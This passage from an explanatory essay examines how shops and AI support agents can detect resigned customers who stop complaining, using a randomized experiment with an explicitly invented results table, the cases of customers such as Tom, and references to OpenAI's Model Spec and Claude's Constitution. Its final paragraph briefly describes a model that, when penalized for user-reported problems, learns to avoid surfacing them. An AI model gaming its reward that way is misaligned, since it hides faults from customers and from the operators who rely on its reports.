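To learn who leaves when leaving gets easier, the shop can offer a random group of customers a free switch to a human agent or a different AI system. Switching should also take no effort, so the new agent should receive the whole history. Some contented customers will switch out of curiosity, so the shop should compare switching rates between customers whose problem was solved and those whose problem wasn't, and look at who later switches back.

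The last check is whether people report confirmed faults less often after a failed complaint than after a successful one, a comparison that New York's caller codes would allow. The shop should also look at how often each person reported faults before that complaint, and follow them for several months, since people may complain harder for a while before they give up.

### A worked example

Suppose the shop randomly picks 3,000 customers whose last chat ended without a complaint and randomly assigns them to three groups of 1,000. The first group keeps the existing long complaint form. The second gets a button that sends a complaint with one tap, but to the same slow queue. The third gets the same button and a promise, which the shop keeps, that a person will look into the problem the same day. After a month, staff check every complaint against the records. The results in this example are invented.

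| | Long form | Button, slow queue | Button, a person today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault, and an earlier complaint had failed | 2 | 6 | 36 |
| Real fault, no earlier complaint | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| No fault found | 8 | 47 | 62 |
| All complaints | 20 | 75 | 130 |

The button alone nearly quadruples complaints. Staff could find no fault behind 39 of the 55 extra complaints, many of which may come from people like Paul, who will complain if it takes only one tap. The increase therefore doesn't prove that hundreds of customers had been suffering in silence, but a manager who dismissed all the new complaints as trivial would overlook 16 customers with real faults.

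Adding the promise brings another 55 complaints, and this time 30 of them come from customers with a real fault whose earlier complaint had failed. They had the same button as the second group, so the effort of complaining can't explain the difference. Most likely, they now expected a complaint to help. The shop can therefore estimate that at least 3 per cent of its silent customers were resigned in the way Tom is. The estimate isn't exact, because a fast answer is also worth more than a slow one and the most resigned customers won't have believed the promise. The rise from 6 to 36 is far too large to be chance, but the rise from 22 to 32 could be.

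The shop shouldn't throw away complaints in which staff found no fault. A payment record doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood someone four times or was condescending. Reading a few dozen of these complaints would show how many are trivial.

The shop also audits 200 silent customers from the same pool and finds that 24 of them (12 per cent) have a real fault. That suggests about 120 per 1,000, although with this sample size the true figure could be from about 80 to 170. Even the better button brought in only 68. The remaining customers haven't noticed the fault, don't mind it or no longer believe what the shop tells them. No complaints channel will reach them, so the shop has to correct their problems from its own records.

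### What an assistant can do in one chat

A model talking to Tom can't run an experiment on him, but it can give him a reason to think this complaint will go differently. If it has his earlier chats, it shouldn't ask him to explain again. It can tell him that he has asked twice and that five weeks is too long, then offer something he hasn't had yet. It should also be specific about what can change, for example by saying that it can't release the money itself but can have a person trace the payment today. If it has no history, it can ask when he posted the parcel instead of "Is there anything else?", because a resigned person can politely say no to that.

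All this helps only if the offer is real. The experiment with doctors suggests that a false promise would please Tom too, but when the refund failed to arrive, he would remember a third wasted chat. For Ines, the model should check whether her card is still valid before asking her anything or telling her that the money is on its way.

*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, announced a new version of OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new passage explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. On that principle, a model that could see Tom's earlier chats should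 treat his "ok, thanks" as weak evidence that he is satisfied. Honesty would require it to tell him what it can't do for him, and respect for his agency would mean telling him who can.

*Claude's Constitution* plays a similar role at Anthropic, which uses it in training and calls it the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document, and says that some models built for specialised uses don't fully fit it. A shop can't take either company's guidelines as evidence of how its own agent treats people like Tom, and would have to test the agent on cases like his.

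Principles are also easier to state than to apply to an ambiguous sign-off. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considered the new version solid but complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers, and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. Tom's "ok, thanks" is a difficult case without any history, because a model that never asks a further question will miss him and one that always asks will annoy Maria.

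How much a model should ask depends on whom it asks. In the earlier example of 100 silent users, asking only the 16 who had already had a chat about the same order would reach 12 resigned customers and bother 4 contented ones. Asking the other 84 as well would reach 8 more resigned customers and bother 76 more contented ones. That is worth doing only if the question helps a resigned customer at least nine and a half times as much as it bothers a contented one. A ten-second question that may recover a $100 refund easily meets that threshold, but a coding assistant's stopping to check whether the programmer is happy with each line would not.

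People who are asked the same question in every chat will stop reading it or click "yes" to dismiss it. Those who answer "no" and see nothing happen will learn once more that speaking up is useless. A model should therefore ask about a problem only once, and only if the answer could change what it does next.

Training can make a model ask about problems too rarely or too often. If the reward falls whenever a user reports a problem, the model will learn not to ask questions that bring problems to light. If it earns a reward for each problem it uncovers, it will learn to question everybody. To find a balance, the operator could have the model ask about problems in a random half of chats, then count how many more problems it finds and how many more people close the window without answering.
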